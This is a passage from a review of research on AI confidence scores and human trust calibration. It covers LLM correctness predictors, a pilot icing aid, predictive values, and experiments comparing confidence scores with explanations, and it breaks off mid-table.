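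*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about this result. Language models tend to get the same questions right, about 80% of the time for factual questions and 75% for mathematics, so one model can predict another's success fairly well by predicting its own. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three smaller models and tested them on questions that one model got right and another got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own internal states now predicted its correctness better than another model's did, by roughly 5%, which suggests that an outside predictor misses a little. On mathematics, a model's own states still gave no advantage.

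In practice this private information rarely reaches the user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assign more confidence to an answer presented as their own than to one presented as the user's, whether or not it is correct. Some wrong answers got close to 0% confidence when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), deliberately simple classifiers that used only surface features of the text matched or beat a model's own confidence on three of six benchmarks.

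Xiao and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the records of eight language models. It predicted each model's correctness better than a predictor trained on that model's records alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Llama3-70B, which is nearly nine times its size, while the probability that Llama assigned to its own answer being correct reached only 0.58.

The largest recent test is of Pinocchio, a predictor that Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026, *Pinocchio*) trained on about 32,000 answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. It takes the question and the answer, along with the names of the model and the benchmark if available, and returns a probability that the answer is correct. They compared these probabilities with the confidence the models stated when asked, using 1,953 answers to questions Pinocchio had not seen in training.

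| Source of the score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 | 0.326 |
| Stated confidence after Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.034 | 0.232 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 | 0.164 |

Platt scaling nearly removed the miscalibration of the stated confidence but did not change its AUROC. Pinocchio was less well calibrated than the corrected scores but still had a much better Brier score, because it separated right answers from wrong ones. Part of that ability could come from recognising hard questions without assessing the answers. To check, Hayes and colleagues took 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others had not. Pinocchio still tended to score the correct answers higher.

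Ranking carries over to new conditions better than calibration does. When Xiao and colleagues moved their predictor from exam questions to trivia, its AUROC was as high as that of a predictor trained on trivia, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Hayes and colleagues applied Pinocchio to thirteen models it had not been trained on, including GPT-6 Astra, and the average AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.81. But on the four of these models for which they tested recalibration, ECE was 0.26, nearly as bad as that of the stated confidence in the table.

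The repair needs only a short record of marked answers from the new setting. One hundred were enough to bring Pinocchio's ECE on the four models down to between 0.06 and 0.08, and Xiao and colleagues got theirs down to 0.03 with 5% of the trivia data. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses simpler predictors, logistic regression and random forests, which take little compute and are easy to inspect, but it needs a new classifier for every dataset. All of these methods need someone to judge which past answers were correct, which is easy for trivia and much harder for legal advice or a treatment plan. Pinocchio is also weakest on the most difficult benchmarks, where even correct answers contain the hedges that usually accompany wrong ones.

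## Pilots shown an icing aid's changing confidence

Years before COBB, McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested confidence scores on pilots who had to act on them. The black box was a neural network that helps pilots deal with ice.

Ice that forms on an aircraft in flight changes how the aircraft handles and can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift from the wing or tail. Conventional sensors mostly detect the ice and not its effect on the controls, and pilots find that effect hard to sense. The wrong response can make things worse. Lowering the nose helps when the wing is stalling but can deepen a stall of the tail.

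An aid that recommends a response saves time only if the recommendation is right. For an earlier study, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had a display that gave commands for responding to it. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave commands or the type of icing was unfamiliar. Pilots therefore needed some way to recognise when the aid was likely to be wrong.

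### Fewer stalls with updated confidence

McGuirl and Sarter split 30 instructor pilots into two groups of 15 and had each pilot fly 28 approaches in a motion simulator. They told the fixed group only the aid's overall reliability, while the updated group saw the aid's confidence change as they flew. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives the overall reliability as 70% and describes the confidence display as a line graph covering the current trial and the previous four.

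The updated group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, and its pilots were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Price reports that the fixed group made twice as many errors on the main task and followed wrong advice more often, particularly when the workload was high.

The updated group also estimated the aid's accuracy better, surprisingly, since the researchers had told the fixed group its overall reliability. Perhaps the fixed group gave more weight to the successes and failures they had seen than to a figure from the briefing. The updated group could see numbers throughout, so its better estimates may come partly from reading the display and not only from better-judged trust.

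The experiment cannot show which part of the display helped. The updated group had a value for the current approach, a record of earlier ones, and a moving line that may simply have reminded pilots that the aid could fail. A third group with only the current value would have isolated the effect of the trend. There was also no group without the aid, so it is unclear whether pilots with the confidence display did better than they would have alone. The score was also reliable by design, since McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as an accurate prediction of the system's own accuracy. The overconfident networks that Guo and colleagues measured would have given pilots a less reliable score.

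It is also unclear how much attention the display required. The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter concluded that the confidence display had not added to the pilots' burden. Price objects that a task everyone fails cannot reveal a difference between groups.

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested a display that showed current confidence without a trend. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. A detection aid then gave its confidence that the image contained an enemy target, as a number on a coloured bar. They calibrated the scores by including targets in 75%, 50% and 25% of the images with those scores. When the images were sharp, participants reported a target on 77%, 52%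 and 34% of these trials, so a score without a trend is enough to change what people do.

Spain and Bliss took this close match, which psychologists call probability matching, as a sign of calibrated behaviour, but there is a better way to use the number. Someone relying on the number alone would be right 75% of the time in both cases by always reporting a target at 75% and never at 25%. The response and false-alarm rates imply that the participants, who had also seen the images, were right only about 70% of the time in both.

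False alarms also rose with the aid's confidence. Participants reported a target in 26% of the empty images when confidence was 25% and in 63% when it was 75%. Some increase is reasonable, because an ambiguous shape is more likely to be a target if three images out of four contain one, but Spain and Bliss saw a form of automation bias here. The aid's description also affected responses. When the images were blurred and the score was 75%, participants who believed they had an advanced expert system reported a target on 20.3 of 24 trials, against 17.8 for those who believed the system was obsolete. This difference is harder to justify, because the scores were equally accurate for both groups.

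### Which probability to show

Several different probabilities can describe the same alarm. Suppose an icing alarm sounds on 90% of the approaches with dangerous ice, which is its hit rate, and on 10% of those without, which is its false-alarm rate. Suppose also that 5% of approaches have dangerous ice, which is the base rate. Out of 1,000 approaches, one would expect:

| | Dangerous ice | No dangerous ice | Total |
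|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

When the alarm sounds, there is dangerous ice in 45 cases out of 140, or about 32%. This is the positive predictive value. With hit rate $h$, false-alarm rate $f$ and base rate $b$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{ice} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32.$$

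The negative predictive value, the chance that silence is correct, is 855/860, or 99.4%. The overall likelihood of success is 900/1,000, or 90%. A pilot who hears "90% accurate" and then hears the alarm could easily conclude there is a 90% chance of ice. That would be true if half of all approaches had dangerous ice. The predictive value can change between routes even when the hit rate stays the same, so a value calculated for winter flights over Canada would be wrong for summer flights over Spain.

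A pilot shouldn't necessarily ignore an alarm that is wrong two times out of three. If a needless response costs $c$ and failing to respond to real ice costs $m$, responding is worthwhile when the probability of ice $p$ satisfies

$$p\,m > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{c+m}.$$

If missing the ice is 20 times as bad as responding needlessly, the threshold for responding is a 1/21 chance of ice, or just under 5%. The chance of ice is 32% when the alarm sounds, well above the threshold, and 0.6% when it is silent, well below it. A pilot given these predictive values can compare them with the threshold directly, but a pilot given hit and false-alarm rates would first have to know the base rate and apply Bayes' rule.

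Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, suspected that this difference explained why earlier experiments on disclosing such numbers had produced conflicting results. In one study they review, people who learned the positive predictive value of a friend-or-foe detector relied on it better. In another, telling operators the hit rate of an automated monitor had no visible benefit. The pattern has exceptions. Rings showing the likelihood of a target on a sonar display did not help people separate targets from noise.

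To compare the numbers directly, Du and colleagues ran an experiment with 60 participants at the University of Michigan. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, while also checking four drone photographs for a person who counted as a threat. Each trial lasted ten seconds. The two tasks were on separate screens, and switching between them took half a second, so checking the photographs had a cost. An imperfect detector called out "Danger" when it registered a threat. Participants received the detector's overall likelihood of success, its two predictive values, or its hit and correct rejection rates. (The correct rejection rate is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.)

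Participants who received predictive values or the overall likelihood relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those who received hit and correct rejection rates, which Du and colleagues recommend against showing directly. Because predictive values are more specific, the researchers had also expected them to work better than the overall likelihood, but they group the two together in their main finding. Predictive values and the overall likelihood stay the same from one alarm to the next, whereas a confidence score is in effect a predictive value for the individual case.

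### Numbers, bars and faces

Even the right probability may not help if reading it takes too much attention. Price distinguishes tasks limited by data, such as finding a target in a blurred image, from tasks limited by mental resources, such as comparing 15 insurance plans. More information can improve performance on the first kind, but a confidence score adds to the mental work of the second. Price thought facial expressions might avoid this problem, because people process emotional signals almost automatically.

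Price's first study measured how much attention different displays demanded while participants also did a block-matching task. The displays included plain numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, verbal categories and faces, and most formats were tested both with and without a number. Task times differed significantly between some displays. In the second study, a system recommended a prescription drug plan to participants, who could agree, disagree or look at more information before choosing.

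The format did not affect how much participants trusted the system, whether Price measured trust by ratings or behaviour. Participants who saw confidence in any format also did no better than those who saw none. Price doubts that they used the scores and suggests they may have judged the system by its reliability over time. She advises designers to test any confidence display against a version without one before paying for it.

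Format can matter in other tasks. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson with the friend-or-foe detector. The display showed the likelihood as a pie chart or a random mesh, either combined with the detector's output or separate from it. Participants relied on the detector more appropriately with the mesh and with the combined display.

A display that changes over time must also change slowly enough for people to follow. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a virtual-reality fighter cockpit that drew on McGuirl and Sarter's trend display. The software revised its assessments several times a second, and the designers found they had to smooth these changes. Pilots found it useful to have a simple indicator showing whether the aircraft's position was offensive, neutral or defensive, along with the trend. The estimated chance of winning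 within the next 30 seconds was hard to compute and would help only if it was reliable.

### A classifier that asks for help

A system can use a confidence score to decide when to request help, instead of leaving the user to interpret the score. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of an image classifier that was right 80% of the time. One used its softmax probability as the confidence score. The other used a second network, trained on top of the classifier to output 1 for correct labels and 0 for wrong ones.

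For each of 50 images, participants saw the image and a message indicating whether the classifier needed assistance. They had five seconds to take over and type their own label, then saw the classifier's label and confidence score and rated their trust. In the first round, participants got a request for assistance whenever the score was below a threshold, which started at 50%. The threshold fell by five points when a participant ignored a request and rose by five when a participant took over without one.

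| Average per 50 images, first round | Softmax probability | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers when the classifier was right | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Classifier errors left uncorrected | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Disuse and misuse both fell by about half. Trust was 34% higher with the learned score, although the classifier was no more accurate. In a second round, a trained model replaced the threshold and predicted whether the participant would help. Trust was 52% higher in that round.

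Each round had only eight participants, and all 16 were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers also worked. The researchers have applied for a patent on the method. The images were clear photographs of things such as cats and ships, so participants could correct the classifier whenever they chose to, something a pilot facing unfamiliar ice cannot do. Participants saw the score only after deciding whether to help, so the requests must have influenced their decisions more directly than the score did.

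In an earlier experiment by Ingram and others, showing an image classifier's softmax probabilities did not increase trust. Warmsley and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the quality of the scores. They may be right, but their experiment compared a good score with a poor one and had no version without a score, so it does not show how much the good score adds to trust.

### When performance drops

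Users can also ignore a score they can see. In an experiment reported in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants used a drone to inspect roads for potholes, either by eye or with its automatic detector. When the simulated weather turned bad, an on-screen indicator showed that the detector's reliability had dropped sharply, to below the participants' own success rate. Participants who had only this indicator kept using the detector about as much as before.

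Other participants also received a cue when their choices suggested too much or too little trust. The software inferred this by comparing the detector's chance of success with the participant's own, then checking whether the participant relied on the detector or on their own judgment. In bad weather, all four groups with cues were better at telling potholes from intact road than the group without, and the difference was statistically significant for verbal cues. Plain accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

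Such prompts don't always work. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants managed uninhabited vehicles by accepting or rejecting automated advice. When their trust was inappropriate, some got a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but making the system more transparent did.

Much less is known about how people adjust after they have seen a system fail. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of trust in AI advice, only one of which deliberately exposed participants to errors. In that study, participants' trust ratings fell more than their reliance did, so measuring trust alone would have overstated the change in their behaviour. None of the six used the kind of formal calibration analysis that Murphy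 and Winkler applied to weather forecasts.

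## Confidence scores compared with explanations in an income-prediction task

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) studied how people used a model that predicted incomes. They found that people can follow a confidence score closely without making better decisions, and then tested whether an explanation of each prediction could serve the same purpose as a score.

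Earlier experiments had often paired people with models that were far better at the task than they were. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the model was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time, so anything that led people to accept more of the model's answers also made them more accurate. Zhang and colleagues wanted a model closer to people in skill, so that accuracy would depend on which answers people accepted, not just how many.

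### Reliance that followed the score

Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The cases came from 1994 census data, which several such experiments have used, including one in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) on how a model's confidence affects people's confidence in themselves. Participants saw eight attributes of each person, such as age, occupation, years of education and marital status. Next to each attribute was the number of people out of ten with that attribute who earned more than $50,000, such as 5 for executives and managers.

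The 72 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They practised on 20 cases and then did 40 more. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw some information from the model, and chose between their answer and the model's. They earned five cents for a correct final answer and lost two for a wrong one. After every case, they learned whether they and the model had been right.

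Zhang and colleagues varied three things, creating eight conditions with nine people in each. Participants either saw the model's confidence score or did not, and either saw its prediction or had to decide without seeing it whether to delegate the case to the model. Half worked with a model that they knew lacked marital status, the most informative attribute. The score appeared as a frequency, with the model's prediction described as "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that these frequencies matched the model's record.

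The researchers also chose the cases so that low confidence scores were as common as high ones. They divided the range from 50% to 100% into five equal bands and drew eight cases from each for every participant. The model was right on about 75% of these cases, as a calibrated model should be, because 75% is the average of the bands' midpoints (55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%). On an ordinary sample it was right 84% of the time. Participants on their own were right 65% of the time.

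Participants who saw scores switched to the model's answer more often overall than participants who did not. The increase was large when the score was above 80%, where relying on the model was most justified. There was little difference between 50% and 80%, though participants who saw scores seemed to switch slightly less below 60%. The interaction between showing the score and its level was F(4,256) = 15.8, where chance alone would give around 1. Without scores, people switched about equally often at every level, so they had not learned from the feedback which cases were hard for the model.

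The effect was just as strong when participants could not see the model's prediction, so the score alone was enough to guide their decisions to delegate to the model. Knowing that the model did not use marital status made no difference. Zhang and colleagues considered this rational, because omitting that attribute lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point.

But the scores did not significantly improve participants' final answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants were 73% accurate with assistance and 65% accurate alone. The model was slightly more accurate than the assisted participants, so they would have done better by accepting all of its predictions.

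The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but its null result makes a large one unlikely. With 40 cases each, chance moves one person's accuracy by about seven percentage points, and the difference between two groups of 36 people by nearly two. Accepting every answer from the system would have raised average accuracy by about two points, from 73% to 75%.

### When people and model err on the same cases

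Zhang and colleagues think the scores did not help because people and the model found the same cases hard. When the model's confidence was high, participants mostly agreed with it already, so they had few answers to switch. When its confidence was low, participants were right to doubt it, but their own answers were no better. The model was more accurate than people in every confidence band, although the gap was smaller at low scores.

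Suppose a calibrated model is 90% confident in its predictions for fifty cases and 60% confident for another fifty, so it gets 45 and 30 of them right. Working alone, Anna and Ben would each get 65 of the 100 right, the average for Zhang's participants. Anna has trouble with the cases where the model is less accurate, while Ben is good at exactly those cases.

| Correct answers | 50 cases scored 90% | 50 cases scored 60% | Total |
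|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Anna alone | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Ben alone | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| Anna, accepting only answers scored 90% | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Ben, accepting only answers scored 90% | 45 | 40 | 85 |

Anna and Ben have the same accuracy, see the same scores and rely on them in the same way, but Ben ends up ten points above the model and Anna five points below it. Anna should accept every answer from the model, including those scored 60%, because her own are worse. Instead, she relies on the model less when its score is low, and loses five correct answers as a result. A low score is a reason to reject an output only if the user has a better answer.

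The overlap between errors also limits what any method of choosing between the two answers can achieve. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, express it through the correlation $\rho$ between the person's errors and the model's. If the person is wrong with probability $e_H$ and the model with probability $e_M$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H e_M + \rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_M(1-e_M)}.$$

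In the income task, the person's error rate $e_H$ was 0.35 and the model's error rate $e_M$ was 0.25. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 9% of all cases, and the model would be wrong but the person right on another 16%. Always choosing the right answer when the two disagreed would therefore raise accuracy from the model's 75% to 91%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong on 19% of cases, and the maximum accuracy would fall to 81%. At a correlation of about 0.79, the person would also be wrong whenever the model was, so choosing between their answers could not improve on the model's accuracy.

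A person and an AI tend to make the same errors when they rely on the same evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, measure this overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. That share must have been large in Zhang's task, because participants saw the same attributes as the model, and the numbers shown next to those attributes came from the model's training data.

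Shared evidence can also mislead people who don't notice it. Suppose a person and a model each estimate an 80% chance that someone earns above $50,000, for exactly the same reasons. The combined estimate should still be 80%. A person who treats the two estimates as independent will multiply odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1, get 16 to 1, and feel 94% sure. Kong and colleagues show that a person who double-counts evidence like this can become less accurate when the AI gets better.

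Two later experiments fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation. Bansal and colleagues found that AI help raised people's accuracy by about a fifth on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, but by only 2% on judging whether book reviews were positive. The AI's errors correlated much more strongly with people's on the book reviews than on the LSAT questions.

The gains were larger in a trivia tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran for *AI, Take the Wheel*, with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. The question writers aimed for questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses. In one part of the game, teams gave their own answer, then saw answers from two AI partners, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer. Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI partner's were right 59.4%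 of the time. Teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for always picking the better of the two AI answers. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of overlapping errors, since the tasks and participants also differed, but all are consistent with larger gains when people and AI make different errors.

### Attribute bars in place of a score

In the example above, Anna can't tell which of the model's 60% answers are wrong, because they all have the same score. An explanation might help her because it differs from case to case. In Experiment 2, Zhang and colleagues gave nine new participants a bar chart in place of the score. The chart had one bar for each attribute, computed with the Shapley method, which divides a prediction into contributions from its inputs. Orange bars showed attributes that pushed the prediction towards an income above $50,000, and blue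 bars showed those that pushed it towards an income below that. Another bar showed the starting point, the prediction for a person with average values.

In principle, a participant could work out the confidence score from the chart, because the bars add up to the model's output and a total close to zero means a prediction close to 50%. Suppose the bars measure log-odds and the starting point is −2. For one person, marital status adds 3 and the other attributes add 2, for a total of 3, or 95%. For another, marital status also adds 3 but the other attributes subtract 1, for a total of 0, or 50%. The largest bar is the same in both charts, so a participant who only asks whether that bar makes sense will find the two predictions equally convincing.

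Zhang and colleagues suspect that this happened. Marital status was often the main reason for predicting a high income, and it was a sensible reason whether or not the model was confident. Participants who saw explanation charts switched to the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level, and their switch rate did not differ significantly from that of participants who saw only the prediction (p = 0.66). Final accuracy was lower with explanations, but not significantly.

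Zhang and colleagues compared the nine participants who saw the charts with two groups of nine from Experiment 1, one with scores and one without. Groups of that size were large enough to detect the effect of scores on switching (p = 0.011), so they would probably have revealed an equally large effect of the charts but could easily have missed a smaller one. The accuracy result is nearly uninformative, because chance alone could produce a six-point difference between two groups of nine. The experiment also tested only one kind of chart, on a model without obvious flaws. It is fair evidence that these bar charts were a poor substitute for a score, but weak evidence about explanations in general.

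### Arguments for the number and for the reason

A calibrated confidence score is quick to use, and users don't need to understand the model. But users can't tell from the score alone which answers with a 90% score are wrong.

An explanation may show that a model reached its answer for a bad reason. An earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite describes a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the picture. A person who saw the explanation could spot the mistake even if the classifier's score was high. But an explanation can also make an answer seem better than it is. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, explanations made people accept more of the model's answers, both correct and incorrect.

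As with misuse and disuse, researchers can tell these effects apart only by counting the AI's right and wrong answers separately. If the AI is right with probability $a$,

$$\text{final accuracy} = a \times \text{agreement} + (1-a) \times \text{recovery}.$$

Agreement is the share of the AI's correct answers that users accept, and recovery is the share of its wrong answers that they correct. An explanation that only persuades users raises agreement and lowers recovery, while one that exposes the AI's errors raises recovery.

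### Evidence that explanations persuade

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,626 people on three tasks: the LSAT questions, the book reviews and a set of beer reviews. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Every assisted group saw the AI's answer and a calibrated confidence score, and some groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer. For the LSAT, it was a short argument adapted from a preparation book.

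On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answers and confidence scores reached 89%. The scores alone could account for this gain. Of the 25 reviews with the highest scores, the AI got 24 right, and of the other 25 it got 18. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on the first 25 and judged the rest with 82% accuracy would also get 89%. But the experiment can't confirm that the scores caused the gain, because no group saw the AI's answers without them.

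Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, people with explanations did better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to see. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence score was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

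*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that explanations can persuade people without making them more accurate. In its experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence to 3.81, while accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. Explanations do not always have this effect. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the AI's certainty affected people's confidence in their decisions, but the type of explanation did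 not.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The combination tended to beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, as in the income task.

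Explanations may work when people are told the correct answers afterwards, which this average doesn't show. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments and separated those that gave participants this feedback. With explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone, by 0.3 standard deviations, while with explanations but no feedback they did worse by about the same amount. However, only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, the range of plausible values for their effect includes zero, and no experiment in the set deliberately varied feedback. Feedback is also not enough by itself. Participants in both Zhang's and Bansal's experiments got it after every case, and explanations did no better than scores in either experiment.

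### Evidence that explanations expose errors

The best result for explanations comes from two further experiments by Cohen and colleagues, one with 100 students on visual puzzles and one with 80 on LSAT questions. Each group had 20 students, and the researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

| Task and what students saw with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Final accuracy |
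|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT: explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, the language model's explanations seem only to have persuaded people, since agreement was high and recovery was very low. But the differences between the assisted groups were not statistically significant, and the groups saw different puzzles and answers from different models. On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations raised both agreement and recovery. Students who read them were the only ones to do better than the AI's 60%, though they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

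The likeliest reason for the contrast is that people can check a written argument about a text against the text itself. To check one about shapes, they first have to translate it back into a picture. The LSAT explanations may also have helped because the researchers had asked the model to comment on every option and not only on the one it chose. A student could then see the case for an answer that the model had rejected. (How readers respond to doubt that language models express in their own words is a separate question.)

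Evidence from the trivia tournament also favours explanations that people can check. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one round, one AI partner agreed with the team's answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second partner's citation, switched to its answer, and were right. But players were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, and these features were not the best guide to a correct answer. The study is observational, so AI partners that cited clues may simply have been right more often.

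Teams were less likely to correct an error when an AI partner shared it, because the players took the agreement as confirmation. When one AI partner repeated a team's wrong answer and the other had the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

### How good the competing scores were

In these experiments, explanations outperformed only poor confidence scores. ChatGPT-5 gave the LSAT probabilities when asked, and Cohen and colleagues did not calibrate them. The probabilities were often very high even when the answer was wrong, so students had little to gain from them. In the tournament, each AI agent came from a different builder and computed its confidence in its own way, so a 93% from one agent was not on the same scale as an 87% from another. When teams chose an answer mainly because of its score, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Zhang and Bansal,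 by contrast, made sure their scores were calibrated before showing them to anyone.

Even an imperfect score may contain more information than people use. On the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been under a fixed rule. The rule accepted the AI's answer if its two highest probabilities were more than ten percentage points apart, and otherwise kept the student's. With the rule, 69.5% of answers would have been correct, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers set the ten-point threshold before looking at the students' results, but they applied the rule only to existing answers and have not tried it with new participants.

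Scores may also affect how carefully people work. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked first alone, then with an AI's suggestion. Later stages added the AI's probabilities, a mark on the suspected tumour, and finally marks that separated areas of high and low confidence. When a suggestion had a score below 90%, clinicians rated their trust and agreement slightly lower and took longer than when it had no score. Scores of 90% or more did not significantly change any of these.

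Rezaeian and colleagues state in their abstract that high scores substantially increased trust and led to overreliance, which reduced accuracy, but their results give this little support. They report that accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high scores (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower with low scores (p = 0.675). The two p-values were probably swapped, because it would be very odd for the smaller difference to be significant and the much larger one not to be. Swapping them back also makes the two estimates about equally precise, as they are for the other three outcomes. If they were swapped, high scores had no detectable effect on accuracy, and clinicians did worse on images with low scores, perhaps only because those images were harder.

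All the clinicians also went through the stages in the same order, so the effects of scores and explanations cannot be separated from those of practice and fatigue. The clinicians reported significantly more stress once the AI marked the suspected tumour than when it gave only a suggestion, but not significantly more mental effort. If the marks caused the added stress, this is a drawback of explanations that cannot be seen by measuring accuracy.

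An explanation of an output can't help people who have to decide before they see that output. Trivia teams faced this problem in another part of the tournament, where any player could interrupt a question to answer it and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an AI partner before it answered, but the mute lasted for the rest of the game, and they had no confidence scores for upcoming questions. One partner answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was "Christ", and its team muted it immediately. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of the decisions came later than the best moment. Zhang's participants had a confidence score for each case, so they could delegate the cases the model was likely to get right and keep the others.

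## What users do when the scores are too high or too low

Users of ordinary systems rarely get scores as well calibrated as those Zhang, Bansal and their colleagues showed their participants. The 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues tested, for example, was overconfident by about 16 percentage points. A user who knew the size of such a bias could allow for it, as people do with a clock that runs ten minutes fast. But the user would first have to notice the bias, then act on the corrected number instead of the displayed one. In experiments, people have managed this only under very favourable conditions.

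### Scores ten points off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants picked a city, saw an AI's choice with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. They were split into three groups of 42, which differed only in the AI's confidence scores. These averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. In all three, the AI followed a script and was right on 70% of the photographs. Participants practised on ten photographs, answered questions about the AI, and then did 30 more. They never learned which answers were right.

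After the practice, participants had to say whether the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the low scores and 26% of those with the high scores chose correctly, slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people in both groups thought the scores were about right.

Participants had little evidence for judging whether the AI's scores were too high or too low. Suppose a participant is right on 65% of the photographs and the AI on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on about half the photographs whether the AI's scores average 60% or 80%, and when they disagree, the participant can't tell who is wrong. *As Confidence Aligns* reports that a participant's own certainty tends to move towards the AI's confidence, which makes it a poor check on the scores too.

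The scores still changed what people did. The lower half of this table comes from a second experiment, in which participants got some feedback and a statement about the AI's calibration.

| Average score | Statement and feedback | Adoption | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | no | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | no | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | no | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
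| 60% | yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
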